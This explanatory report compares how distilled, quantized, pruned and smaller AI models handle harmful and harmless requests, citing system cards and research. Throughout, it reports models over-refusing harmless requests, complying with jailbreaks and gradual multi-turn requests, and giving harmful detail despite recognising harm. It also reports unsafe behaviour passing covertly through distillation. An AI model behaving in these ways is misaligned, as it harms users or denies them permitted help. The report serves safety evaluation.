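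*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that refusal and compliance vary less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, and attributes this to the developers' safety training. The evidence is suggestive at most, since neither statistical test was significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). Models within the StableLM and Qwen families also differ from one another, so a family's record is not a safe substitute for testing the particular model.

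### Small and large models from one developer

Many operators choose between tiers of commercial models, such as Anthropic's Haiku (small), Sonnet and Opus. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 compares it with larger models on single requests, both harmful ones and harmless ones on sensitive subjects. For harmful requests, Anthropic reports the share of responses that were harmless, which the table converts to the share that were harmful. The ranges are Anthropic's margins of error.

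| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62% (±0.21) | 0.02% (±0.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71% (±0.22) | 0.02% (±0.04) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% (±0.29) | 0.08% (±0.09) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.28% (±0.20) | 4.26% (±0.75) |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were indistinguishable on both measures. Haiku 4.5 gave about half as many harmful answers as Opus 4.1, a larger and slightly older model. By these figures, switching to Haiku 4.5 would not have increased harmful answers to requests like those in the test.

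Haiku 3.5, the previous small model, gave the fewest harmful answers but refused far more harmless requests. If 5% of the harmless requests in the running example touched on sensitive subjects, Haiku 3.5 would refuse about 211 of them and Haiku 4.5 about one. On the 1,000 harmful requests, Haiku 3.5 would give about three fewer harmful answers than Haiku 4.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in Anthropic's test.

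Averages across subjects could still hide a weak area. Haiku 4.5 differed from the other models mainly on scientific subjects such as biological and radiological weapons, where it occasionally gave high-level information, apparently treating the requests as academic. Anthropic judged the information far too general to be used for harm. An operator that allows no increase in any category of harm would need separate results for these subjects.

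OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares a full-size reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini on harmful biology requests. The table shows the share of answers that OpenAI's automated graders judged unsafe for these two models and the company's older o3 model.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from testers with biosafety PhDs | 6.4% | 7.9% | 17.1% |
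| Adversarial sample of real users' prompts | 3.2% | 4.3% | 10.1% |

The mini model did slightly better on both tests, but the gap of about a percentage point could be due to chance, and we can't tell without the number of prompts. The difference between generations is much larger than the difference between sizes. The results don't include matching over-refusal rates, so the mini model might also refuse more legitimate biology questions. They also cover the models alone, without the separate monitors that OpenAI runs on biological content.

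These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different prompts and OpenAI chose hard ones. OpenAI builds its production benchmarks around cases its models handled badly, and it warns in its later system card for GPT-5.1 that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

The ranking of larger and smaller models can also change from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with mean scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In generation 3.0, Flash was more sycophantic, scoring 1.53 to Pro's 1.46. This reversal suggests that a comparison of two tiers may not hold after an update, although sycophancy is not the same as harmful compliance.

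Even within one tier, a new version can handle harmful requests better and harmless ones worse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity cases in the company's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. An operator whose customers include many security engineers could find the new version less useful, although it is safer by the usual measure.

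### Long conversations and other languages

Results from single requests may not hold in long conversations, where a user can approach a harmful subject gradually. Anthropic generated conversations of up to 15 turns in high-risk areas such as biological weapons, romance scams and violent extremism. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some areas, even though it had the lowest rate of harmful answers to single requests. Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any area, and Anthropic says its results were largely similar to Sonnet 4.5's.

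Part of the difference was that Haiku 3.5 more often kept relying on a legitimate purpose the user had stated at the start, while Haiku 4.5 was better at detecting when later questions no longer fit that purpose. A model could therefore refuse nearly every blunt harmful request and still give a harmful answer to a user who works up to the request over ten messages.

Very small open models can give fewer harmful answers because they comprehend poorly. In the multi-turn test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B complied with 30.0% of harmful requests and Qwen3 14B with 45.7%, although the smaller model complied more often on direct requests. MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 52.9% of harmful requests when asked directly but only 1.4% over several turns. It often failed to follow the conversation, so the low figure does not make it a safe choice for long chats. It would also have trouble following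 ordinary users' long, complicated questions.

Evidence on languages other than English is thinner. Wang and colleagues found that small models rarely complied with harmful requests in languages with little training data, which they attribute mainly to the models' poor command of those languages. Yi and colleagues found that the Phi models, which resisted some other attacks well, failed against requests in such languages. Both results concern deliberate attacks, so they don't establish how often a small model refuses or mishandles ordinary requests from, say, Swahili speakers.

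OpenAI's general tests of harmful content cover several languages, but a combined rate could hide a weakness in one of them. An operator with users in many languages therefore has little published evidence to rely on and should test each major language separately. It should also measure answer quality, since a model that doesn't understand a language will appear safe in it.

### Clinical safety and a sixtyfold energy gap

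Compliance rates don't cover every way a cheaper model might do harm. When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the model may miss the warning signs or respond badly, even though the person may not be asking for anything harmful. *Quantifying the Relationship Between Clinical Safety and Environmental Impact in Therapeutic LLMs* (Safaei, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models handle such conversations with estimates of the energy they use.

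The safety scores come from K-Bench, a public benchmark of simulated therapy conversations in which a language model plays the patient. It uses 200 cases from a larger pool. Patients in the pool have one, several or none of four risks (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse), with three levels of openness about them. An automated judge scores the tested model's responses against a rubric based on clinicians' ratings. Safaei and colleagues used the risk score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the tested model's awareness of risk, its judgement of risk and how well it explores that risk with the patient.

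The leaderboard had 90 configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and reasoning setting. The researchers could estimate the conversations' energy use for 47 configurations, covering 13 models, but did not measure it. The estimates came from EcoLogits, a software package that combines information about a model with assumptions about its hardware, data centre and electricity supply.

| Model | Best risk score | Estimated energy per million output tokens |
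|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.02 | 6.4390 kWh |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.41 | 0.1095 kWh |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.27 | 0.0846 kWh |

By these estimates, Haiku 4.5 uses 98.3% less energy than GPT-5.5 and scores 2.61 points lower. Another model in the study's table scored 95.15, less than a point below the top score, and used an estimated 1.98 kWh, a saving of 69%. A third used an estimated 4.86 kWh, 44 times as much as Haiku 4.5, and scored 90.43.

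The sixtyfold gap is uncertain because the companies don't publish the information needed to check it. For a 300-token answer, the estimates are 0.033 Wh for Haiku 4.5 and 1.93 Wh for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is about six times the median that Oviedo and colleagues simulated for answers of that length from models with more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 may be much larger than those models, or the EcoLogits estimate may be based on less efficient servers. Even if GPT-5.5 uses only a tenth of the estimate, Haiku 4.5 would use 83% less energy.

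The comparison is also per million tokens, so it doesn't account for how much each model writes. Haiku 4.5 would need to write about 59 times as much as GPT-5.5 to cancel the estimated saving, which is unlikely in a conversation, but longer answers could still noticeably reduce it.

Haiku 4.5 scored an average of 2.61 points lower than GPT-5.5 over 200 conversations, and how much that matters depends on how the loss was distributed. Haiku 4.5 could have scored about 2.6 points lower in every conversation, perhaps by asking slightly less thorough follow-up questions. The average would be the same if it had matched GPT-5.5 in 194 conversations and scored 87 points lower in each of the other six. If those six involved patients at risk of suicide, few clinics would accept the saving.

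The gap looks larger when measured as a shortfall from a perfect score. GPT-5.5 falls 3.98 points short and Haiku 4.5 falls 6.59 short, about two-thirds more. But changing the prompt while keeping the same model and reasoning setting changed scores by between −2.72 and +6.07 points, so an operator might recover the difference by finding a better prompt. The automated judge also differed from the clinicians by an average of about 4 points on each dimension of the rubric. Such errors partly cancel over 200 conversations, unless the judge is biased towards one model's style.

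Each model's figure is its best across several configurations, which tends to favor a model tested in more of them. The study gives no margin of error for the difference between the two models. Safaei and colleagues caution that small differences may not matter clinically and that a score such as 85.27 doesn't establish safety by itself. They recommend looking at individual cases and at each dimension of the score, which would show whether Haiku 4.5 lost points for minor omissions or for missed emergencies.

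### Whether extra reasoning helps

An operator worried about a small model's judgement could let it reason before it answers, but in the therapy study this made no consistent difference. A high reasoning setting scored better than no reasoning in 4 of 12 comparisons, and a low setting in 5 of 9. GPT-5.5 scored best with reasoning off. EcoLogits used the same energy-per-token estimate for every setting of a model, so the study can't show how much electricity the extra reasoning used.

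Anthropic's figures on single harmful requests are mixed as well. With extended thinking, its name for this mode, the rate of harmful answers fell from 1.55% to 0.94% for Opus 4.1 and from 0.84% to 0.57% for Sonnet 4.5. The rate for Haiku 4.5 was effectively unchanged, at 0.60% without extended thinking and 0.64% with it. Refusals of harmless requests fell slightly in all three models, but they were already close to zero.

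The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) also describes a mixed effect on harmful output in most of the models it covers. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, improving in most categories. The researchers found that the models usually identified a request as controversial in their reasoning, but often still gave a good deal of detail.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests provide evidence in favour of reasoning. Across four categories of harm, its fast model, gpt-5-main, gave unsafe answers to 2.2% to 6.6% of prompts, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% for its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The two models were trained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Still, an operator that switched from the reasoning model to the fast one to save energy would get more than ten times as many unsafe answers on these prompts.

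Reasoning also lengthens answers, which can use up the energy saved by a smaller model. For Haiku 4.5, the extra tokens would not have measurably reduced harmful answers.

### When to replace the large model outright

Among the published comparisons, the case for simply replacing a larger model with a smaller one is strongest for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both are Anthropic models of the same generation, and Anthropic tested them on the same harmful and harmless requests. The combined margins of error make it unlikely that Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful answers is more than about 0.2 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5's. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a difference of that size would mean about two extra harmful answers, well within a margin of ten. The long-conversation results also support this replacement, but an operator would still need to check the sensitive scientific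 subjects and its own users' languages.

Switching from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen2.5-7B is at the other extreme. Pal's intervals for the two models don't overlap on plain requests or on jailbreaks, and the estimated increase in the example above is about 100 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. Differences in how Pal ran the models might explain part of that gap, but an operator would have to show this on its own equipment before switching.

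Most choices fall between these two and need evidence about the exact versions of both models, running with the prompt, precision and reasoning setting that users will get. The operator should compare the models on both harmful answers and needless refusals, and have people check the judge's labels for both, because the judge may be less reliable on the smaller model. The tests should cover more than the most alarming subjects, because in Pal's jailbreak tests, ten of the twelve models complied more often with requests about cybercrime and fraud than with those about misinformation or chemical and biological weapons.

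The evidence an operator needs also depends on the service. A tool that summarises invoices for a company's own staff will receive few harmful requests, so good results on direct requests and over-refusal may be enough. A public chatbot also needs results on jailbreaks and long conversations. For a mental health service, low compliance with harmful requests is weak evidence that the model will recognise a patient in danger, so clinicians should read the conversations in which the smaller model scored worst. If those failures are serious but confined to a recognisable kind of conversation, the operator could keep the large model for those conversations and use the small one for the rest.

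## Distilling or compressing a model without losing its refusals

An operator that can't find a good enough small model can make one by distilling its large model into a smaller one, or by compressing the large model by storing its weights at lower precision or removing some of its layers. The result is a new model, so the original's published safety tests don't cover it. Either method can weaken refusals while scores for ordinary usefulness stay the same or rise.

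### How distillation works

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers to a set of prompts. The student is usually a small model already trained to chat and to refuse harmful requests. At each position in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely. It does this by reducing the loss, which here is −log q, where q is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's token. The loss is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and about 2.3 when q is 0.1.

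This version needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their internal probabilities. With access to those probabilities, a developer can train the student to match them all. Suppose the teacher gives one word a 60% chance and another 30%. A written answer shows the student only one of them, while the probabilities show that both were reasonable. The mismatch is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log p − log q over tokens drawn from the teacher, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combine the two:

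loss = (1 − α) × loss on reference answers + α × KL divergence

They set α to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight.

If a student model is distilled only on harmless prompts, its training data contain no refusals, and the loss stays the same if the student loses its ability to refuse. Each training step still changes weights that its refusals may depend on. Refusals also seem easy to disturb. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction in the model's internal activations.

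### Harmless training data and the prompt template

Budathoki and colleagues distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. They used about 11,400 harmless instructions and varied the prompt template, the text that surrounds each request. The chat template has special markers where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while the plain template has ordinary headings. In the main tests, every distilled model received requests in its chat template, as it would in normal use.

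The table gives compliance rates on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain template | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
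| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On two other benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, distillation with the chat template raised compliance by 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points.

Operators should also compare the student with the large model it replaces. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8.7% of the HarmBench requests. Replacing it with the undistilled 3B model would raise that rate by 3.5 percentage points, while the version distilled with the chat template would raise it by 31.

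The teacher probably doesn't cause most of this damage. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the same instructions without a teacher, again in the chat template, its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 53.2%, slightly higher than with a teacher.

The plain template limits the damage but loses much of the gain in usefulness, which the researchers measured by how much answers overlapped with reference answers. Llama's score rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with the chat template but only to 24.8 with the plain one. Gemma's rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template but only to 23.6 with the plain one, so the plain template kept about a sixth of the improvement. For Qwen it kept just under a quarter.

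Splitting the training examples evenly between the two templates gave uneven results. Gemma kept most of its improvement in usefulness, but its SORRY-Bench rate was still 38.9%. Llama also kept most of its improvement, and it complied with 23.1% of HarmBench requests, compared with 29.8% after training with the plain template alone. The 29.8% figure may be unusual, since two other versions of the loss gave about 12.5% with that template. With the chat template, those versions still gave more than 26%.

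It isn't clear why the template matters so much. Another test gave the teacher and the student the same instructions in different templates. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 16.9% when only the teacher used the chat template and 18.3% when only the student did, compared with 51.4% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters most, but the chat template did little harm when only one model used it. The mismatch may also have made the teacher's probabilities harder to learn from, and the comparison doesn't include usefulness scores that could show whether it did.

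Measurements inside the models suggest that chat-template training disturbs the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. On a scale where 1 means no change, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.97–0.99 after plain-template training and 0.53–0.75 after chat-template training. In a test on only 40 harmful requests, adding the original direction back to the plain-template students cut compliance from 7.5–15% to 0–5%. These students might also have refused more harmless requests, which the study didn't measure.

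Student models should also receive requests in the chat template after deployment. Even before distillation, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 35.4% of HarmBench requests in the plain template, almost three times its rate in the chat template.

### Training on a teacher's refusals

If harmless data cause the problem, an obvious fix is to add harmful requests paired with good refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this to improve safety in many languages. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on its answers. For the main runs they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, about 0.5% of the total.

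They then tested the models on 3,150 different prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of them. All three students gave unsafe answers more often after training on the teacher's answers than before. The table also includes results from a second training run, which used only the teacher's simple refusals, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Student | Unsafe answers: before / all teacher answers / simple refusals only | Maths: before / all teacher answers / simple refusals only |
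|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% / 13.9% / 5.9% | 70.4% / 62.6% / 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% / 21.6% / 12.0% | 60.6% / 53.0% / 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% / 8.3% / 4.0% | 92.1% / 87.5% / 87.7% |

When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was not statistically significant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result, 19.8%. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.85 to 8.4 points.

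Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations but directly tested only one, that students may have learned the wrong lesson from "boundary" answers, in which the teacher discusses a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A language model classed 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, and roughly halved Gemma's rate of unsafe answers compared with training on all the answers.

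That result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the filtered set was much smaller, which could itself have reduced the damage. It also left out the roughly 10% of answers that were neither boundary cases nor simple refusals, and some of those may have been outright failures by the teacher.

Such failures are central to another explanation, that distillation amplifies the teacher's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues don't test this directly. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) offers some indirect support, finding that students pick up a teacher's errors disproportionately, but it doesn't study refusals.

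The remaining explanation, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most important, is that narrow training makes the student forget its earlier safety training. Their evidence is the fall in maths scores. But with simple refusals only, Llama's maths score fell even further while its unsafe answers dropped by more than half. A model can therefore lose general ability without becoming less safe.

Some of the increase in unsafe answers may come from better comprehension. Before training, 87% of Qwen3 8B's replies in Swahili were unusable. After training, the unusable share fell by about 10 percentage points and the unsafe share rose by a similar amount, although the training data contained no Swahili. A student model that improves in a language can therefore need new safety tests in that language.

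Training only on refusals risks over-refusal. The study tests mathematics but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the simple-refusal models might reject many more of them. *SafeSteer* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, because its students learned safety behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet they did not become prone to over-refusal. However, that test used ordinary instructions, which are easier than harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

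A student model distilled from a safe teacher isn't necessarily safe. In *DART* (2026), a student learned to reason about when groups of people should be treated differently, but it didn't acquire the teacher's safeguards. Unsafe behavior can also pass to students through data that look harmless, according to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). An operator that distils from an outside model therefore needs to test the student even after checking the data.

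### Distilled reasoning models

Developers often distil reasoning models. In early 2025, for example, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a distilled R1 model was less safe than the original model in every safety test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled this way systematically became less safe, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering.

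The size of the loss depends on the test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six distilled models with the models they started from. Average accuracy at identifying risky content in Chinese fell only from 76.2% to 74.0%, and further safety training raised it to 83.1%. These figures don't establish how much harmful compliance changed, because a model can recognise risky content and still produce it.

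Distillation can also make a model refuse too much. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models refused 32.0% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-trained models. But when prompts included examples of protecting private information, the distilled models leaked it only 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary models. Combining these results into a single safety score would hide both changes.

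Methods to restore refusals in reasoning models usually add safety examples after distillation, and some make the model refuse many more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two such methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a 7B Qwen model distilled from R1. Both produced perfect safety scores when a long text stated the harmful aim outright, but they were less reliable when the model had to piece the aim together from fragments. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

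In the running example, if 1% of the 99,000 harmless requests resembled XSTest prompts, the original distilled model would refuse about 16 of them and the SafePATH version about 408. The example has only 1,000 harmful requests, so a repair like this could easily block more harmless requests than harmful answers.

Training on short, standard refusals can restore refusal but may substantially weaken reasoning, according to the survey of earlier methods in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), student models trained on longer, safe responses from R1, a stronger model, still gave harmful answers. Some of R1's reasoning missed the danger, went back and forth on whether to help, or included harmful details before reaching a safe answer. The researchers filtered out reasoning with these patterns before training again.

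*ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a way to train a student model to refuse without teaching it another model's reasoning style. The student receives harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse, a guard model filters the student's answers, and the student trains on those that pass. When the researchers used data from a different model instead, safety sometimes improved, by 25.3% in one case, but reasoning scores fell in every pairing they tried. For an operator that wants to keep a distilled model's reasoning ability, the student's own refusals seem to be better training data.

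### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization requires no teacher and often no training. Model weights are commonly stored in 16 bits each. A typical 4-bit version rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, for a total of about 4.5 bits per weight. This shrinks the weights of a 70B model from 140 gigabytes to about 39. With 32 users in a batch, the weight data read from memory per generated token falls from about 4.4 gigabytes to 1.2. The stored record of the earlier conversation stays the same size unless the operator compresses that too, so quantization probably saves proportionally less energy in long conversations.

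Rounding changes every weight slightly, and researchers disagree about what that does to refusals. Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 400 jailbreak prompts. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 520 plain harmful requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) covers harmful medical requests. The table gives the change from 16-bit to 4-bit weights.

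| Models | Harmful requests | Change in compliance at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models below 2B, average | Plain | +2.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Jailbreaks | −10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Jailbreaks | −2.3 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3 4B | Jailbreaks | +3.8 points (not significant after correction) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medical | +6.6 points |
| Meditron 7B | Medical | +2.9 points |

(The medical figures are falls in the refusal rate, which would overstate the change in compliance if some of the answers were harmless.)

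At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it wasn't simply better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B showed no significant change on these prompts. In a different test that started each reply with a few compliant words, an automated judge found that Qwen continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% at 16 bits. One kind of safety test could therefore miss a change that another detects.

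At 8 bits, none of Kaya's three models showed a significant change in its overall rate, although the judge's label changed for between 3% and 10% of prompts. The changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. A handful of newly harmful answers therefore isn't enough to show damage unless the operator also checks for newly refused ones.

To find out why 4-bit rounding mattered, Kaya altered the original weights by the same amount in other ways. Random changes moved compliance by a few points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the rounding errors reversed the effect. Applying half the rounding error to Llama barely affected how well it predicted ordinary text, yet compliance still fell by 5.8 points. The effect depends on the particular errors a quantization method makes, so neither the number of bits nor a normal score on ordinary text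 can show that refusals have survived.

Abbas and colleagues show that counting refusals by keyword can easily mislead. A common keyword detector found only a third of the refusals that people identified in their labelled sample. It missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or came after a long introduction. Even after they corrected these faults, the detector suggested a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits, whereas they estimated a 2.6-point rise in harmful compliance with the help of human labels.

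The average also hides large differences. Measured with the corrected detector, the share of harmful requests that SmolLM2 1.7B failed to refuse rose by 18.5 percentage points at 4 bits but fell by 10.2 points at 8 bits. With the 8-bit method, the model's answers also depended on which other requests were in the same batch, so an operator should run safety tests with batches like those it uses in service.

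Other measurements found little or no effect. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a classifier labelled 2.0% of responses toxic at 2 bits, 2.4% at 4 and 2.2% at 8. Those are 10, 12 and 11 responses out of 500, too few to detect a modest change. The classifier also measured toxic wording, not whether the model helped with harmful requests. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), people rated the safety of quantized Llama models. The best 4-bit method scored within 0.5% of the 16-bit model, while a 2-bit method did noticeably worse.

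On present evidence, 8-bit weights are the safer default, and 4-bit weights need a direct comparison with the original model. The choice of model can matter more than quantization. In the medical study, refusal rates at 16 bits ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models, a far larger difference than any change caused by quantization.

The easiest repair is to try another quantization method. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, did not significantly change either Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B in Kaya's tests. Kaya cites another audit in which no Q4_K_M version changed refusal by more than 3 points, while some other methods changed it by as much as 57. Q4_K_M uses about 5 bits per weight, so a 70B model would take about 44 gigabytes instead of 39, and an 8-bit version would take about 74. For an operator with enough memory, either format could be simpler than retraining.

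A more involved repair includes safety in quantization. Some quantization methods use sample data to decide how to round or adjust the weights. *Q-resafe* (2025) compares the effects of ordinary, useful samples and harmful ones before applying a safety patch. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety while quantizing models that had lost some of it in fine-tuning. Its average score for harmful answers was 7.64%, 5.15 points below the best alternative in the study, and at 8 bits it kept task accuracy comparable with other methods. Neither measure covers over-refusal, so an operator would have to check that separately.

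### Removing or skipping layers

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Pruning permanently removes some layers, which reduces the model's size and the computation per token. Another approach keeps every layer but skips some for tokens that seem to need less processing. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested both approaches on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

Two pruning methods each left a model with 24 layers. ShortGPT deleted layers, and LaCo merged them. On harmful prompts in a test from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, the ShortGPT model gave unsafe answers to 60.4% and the LaCo model to 41.7%, compared with 8.3% for the full model. The ShortGPT model also refused 76.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the LaCo model refused 46.4%. Both pruned models solved fewer than 3% of the maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 70.4% for the full model.

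Neither method saved any computation on the WildJailbreak prompts. The pruned models fell into repetitive loops in around nine out of ten answers or more. They used more than three times as much computation per response as the full model, although each token passed through a quarter fewer layers. These results are probably a worst case for pruning, since retraining might repair some of the damage, but an operator that counted only the layers removed would wrongly expect to save computation.

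Skipping layers does less damage. FlexiDepth, an earlier method, selects which of the last 16 layers to run for each token. SafeDepth does this for all 32 layers, based partly on whether the model is processing the prompt or generating its answer. When a token skips a layer, a small added component approximates the missing work, and the model still stores the information that later tokens need to refer back to that token.

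Li and Harris trained SafeDepth's layer selector in two stages without changing the original model. In the first, it learned to skip layers while preserving the model's ordinary output. In the second, they took prompts that drew unsafe answers, changed the decision to run or skip a layer, and generated each answer again. When a change made the answer safe, they tried it on individual tokens to find which ones mattered. They then trained the selector to favour the successful changes, using harmless requests as a check against new refusals.

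The table compares both methods with the full model. Computation is in trillions of matrix operations per complete response.

| | Full Llama 3 8B | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Unsafe answers, human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| Refusals, harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 21.88% | 5.47% | 8.59% |
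| Refusals, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| Correct answers, GSM8K | 70.36% | 65.66% | 66.64% |
| Computation, WildJailbreak | 3.969 | 7.072 | 5.340 |
| Computation, GSM8K | 3.697 | 3.193 | 2.598 |

On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth gives fewer unsafe answers than FlexiDepth and uses 24.5% less computation. However, it gives more than three times as many unsafe answers as the full model and uses 35% more computation. The full model often refuses these prompts, and its answers average 123 tokens, against 252 for SafeDepth and 358 for FlexiDepth. On the maths problems, which all three models have a reason to answer, SafeDepth uses 29.7% less computation than the full model and is 3.7 points less accurate.

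The WildJailbreak percentages are consistent with a test of only 96 prompts, in which the full model gave 8 unsafe answers, FlexiDepth 40 and SafeDepth 29. Chance could explain part of the 11-answer difference between FlexiDepth and SafeDepth. But SafeDepth also did better than FlexiDepth on four other sets of harmful requests, including the two in the table, so the evidence that it is safer is stronger than the evidence for how much safer.

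Safety also depends on which layers the model runs, as well as how many. With FlexiDepth, restoring every skipped layer while the model read the prompt cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 41.7% to 9.6% and raised refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 27.6%. Restoring them only while it wrote the answer cut unsafe answers to 36.4% and XSTest refusals to 4.8%. Running all the layers in both phases cut unsafe answers to 7.6% and XSTest refusals to 7.2%, but loses the saving from skipping layers.

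A model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. Li and Harris found a clear signal of harmful intent by layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had such a signal at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer. In a few cases, running or skipping one later layer changed a refusal into compliance or the reverse. A model could therefore pass a safety check on its internal values and still give harmful answers.

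SafeDepth's second training stage lowered unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.2% and refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 4.0%. The 46.8% figure doesn't fit a 96-prompt test, so it may come from a different set. The drawbacks were fairly small, with computation rising 4.8% and GSM8K accuracy falling 1.1 points.

In the running example, suppose 900 harmful requests resemble HarmBench, 100 resemble WildJailbreak, and the harmless requests need about as much computation as GSM8K problems. The full model would give about 42 harmful answers, FlexiDepth 149 and SafeDepth 82. SafeDepth would use about 29% less computation than the full model, but it would also give 40 more harmful answers, which exceeds a margin of ten.

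The electricity saving could be smaller than 29%. A count of matrix operations leaves out the energy used to fetch weights from memory, and in a batch of 32 requests the chip must fetch a layer's weights even if only one request uses that layer. An operator would need to measure SafeDepth's energy use on a busy server before counting the skipped operations as saved energy.

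## Routing requests between a small and a large model

SafeDepth varies how much of one model each token passes through. An operator can also keep a large and a small model, both unaltered, and choose between them for each request. Each model's safety tests still apply to that model, but they don't measure the safety of the whole service, which also depends on which requests each model receives.

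### How a router chooses a model

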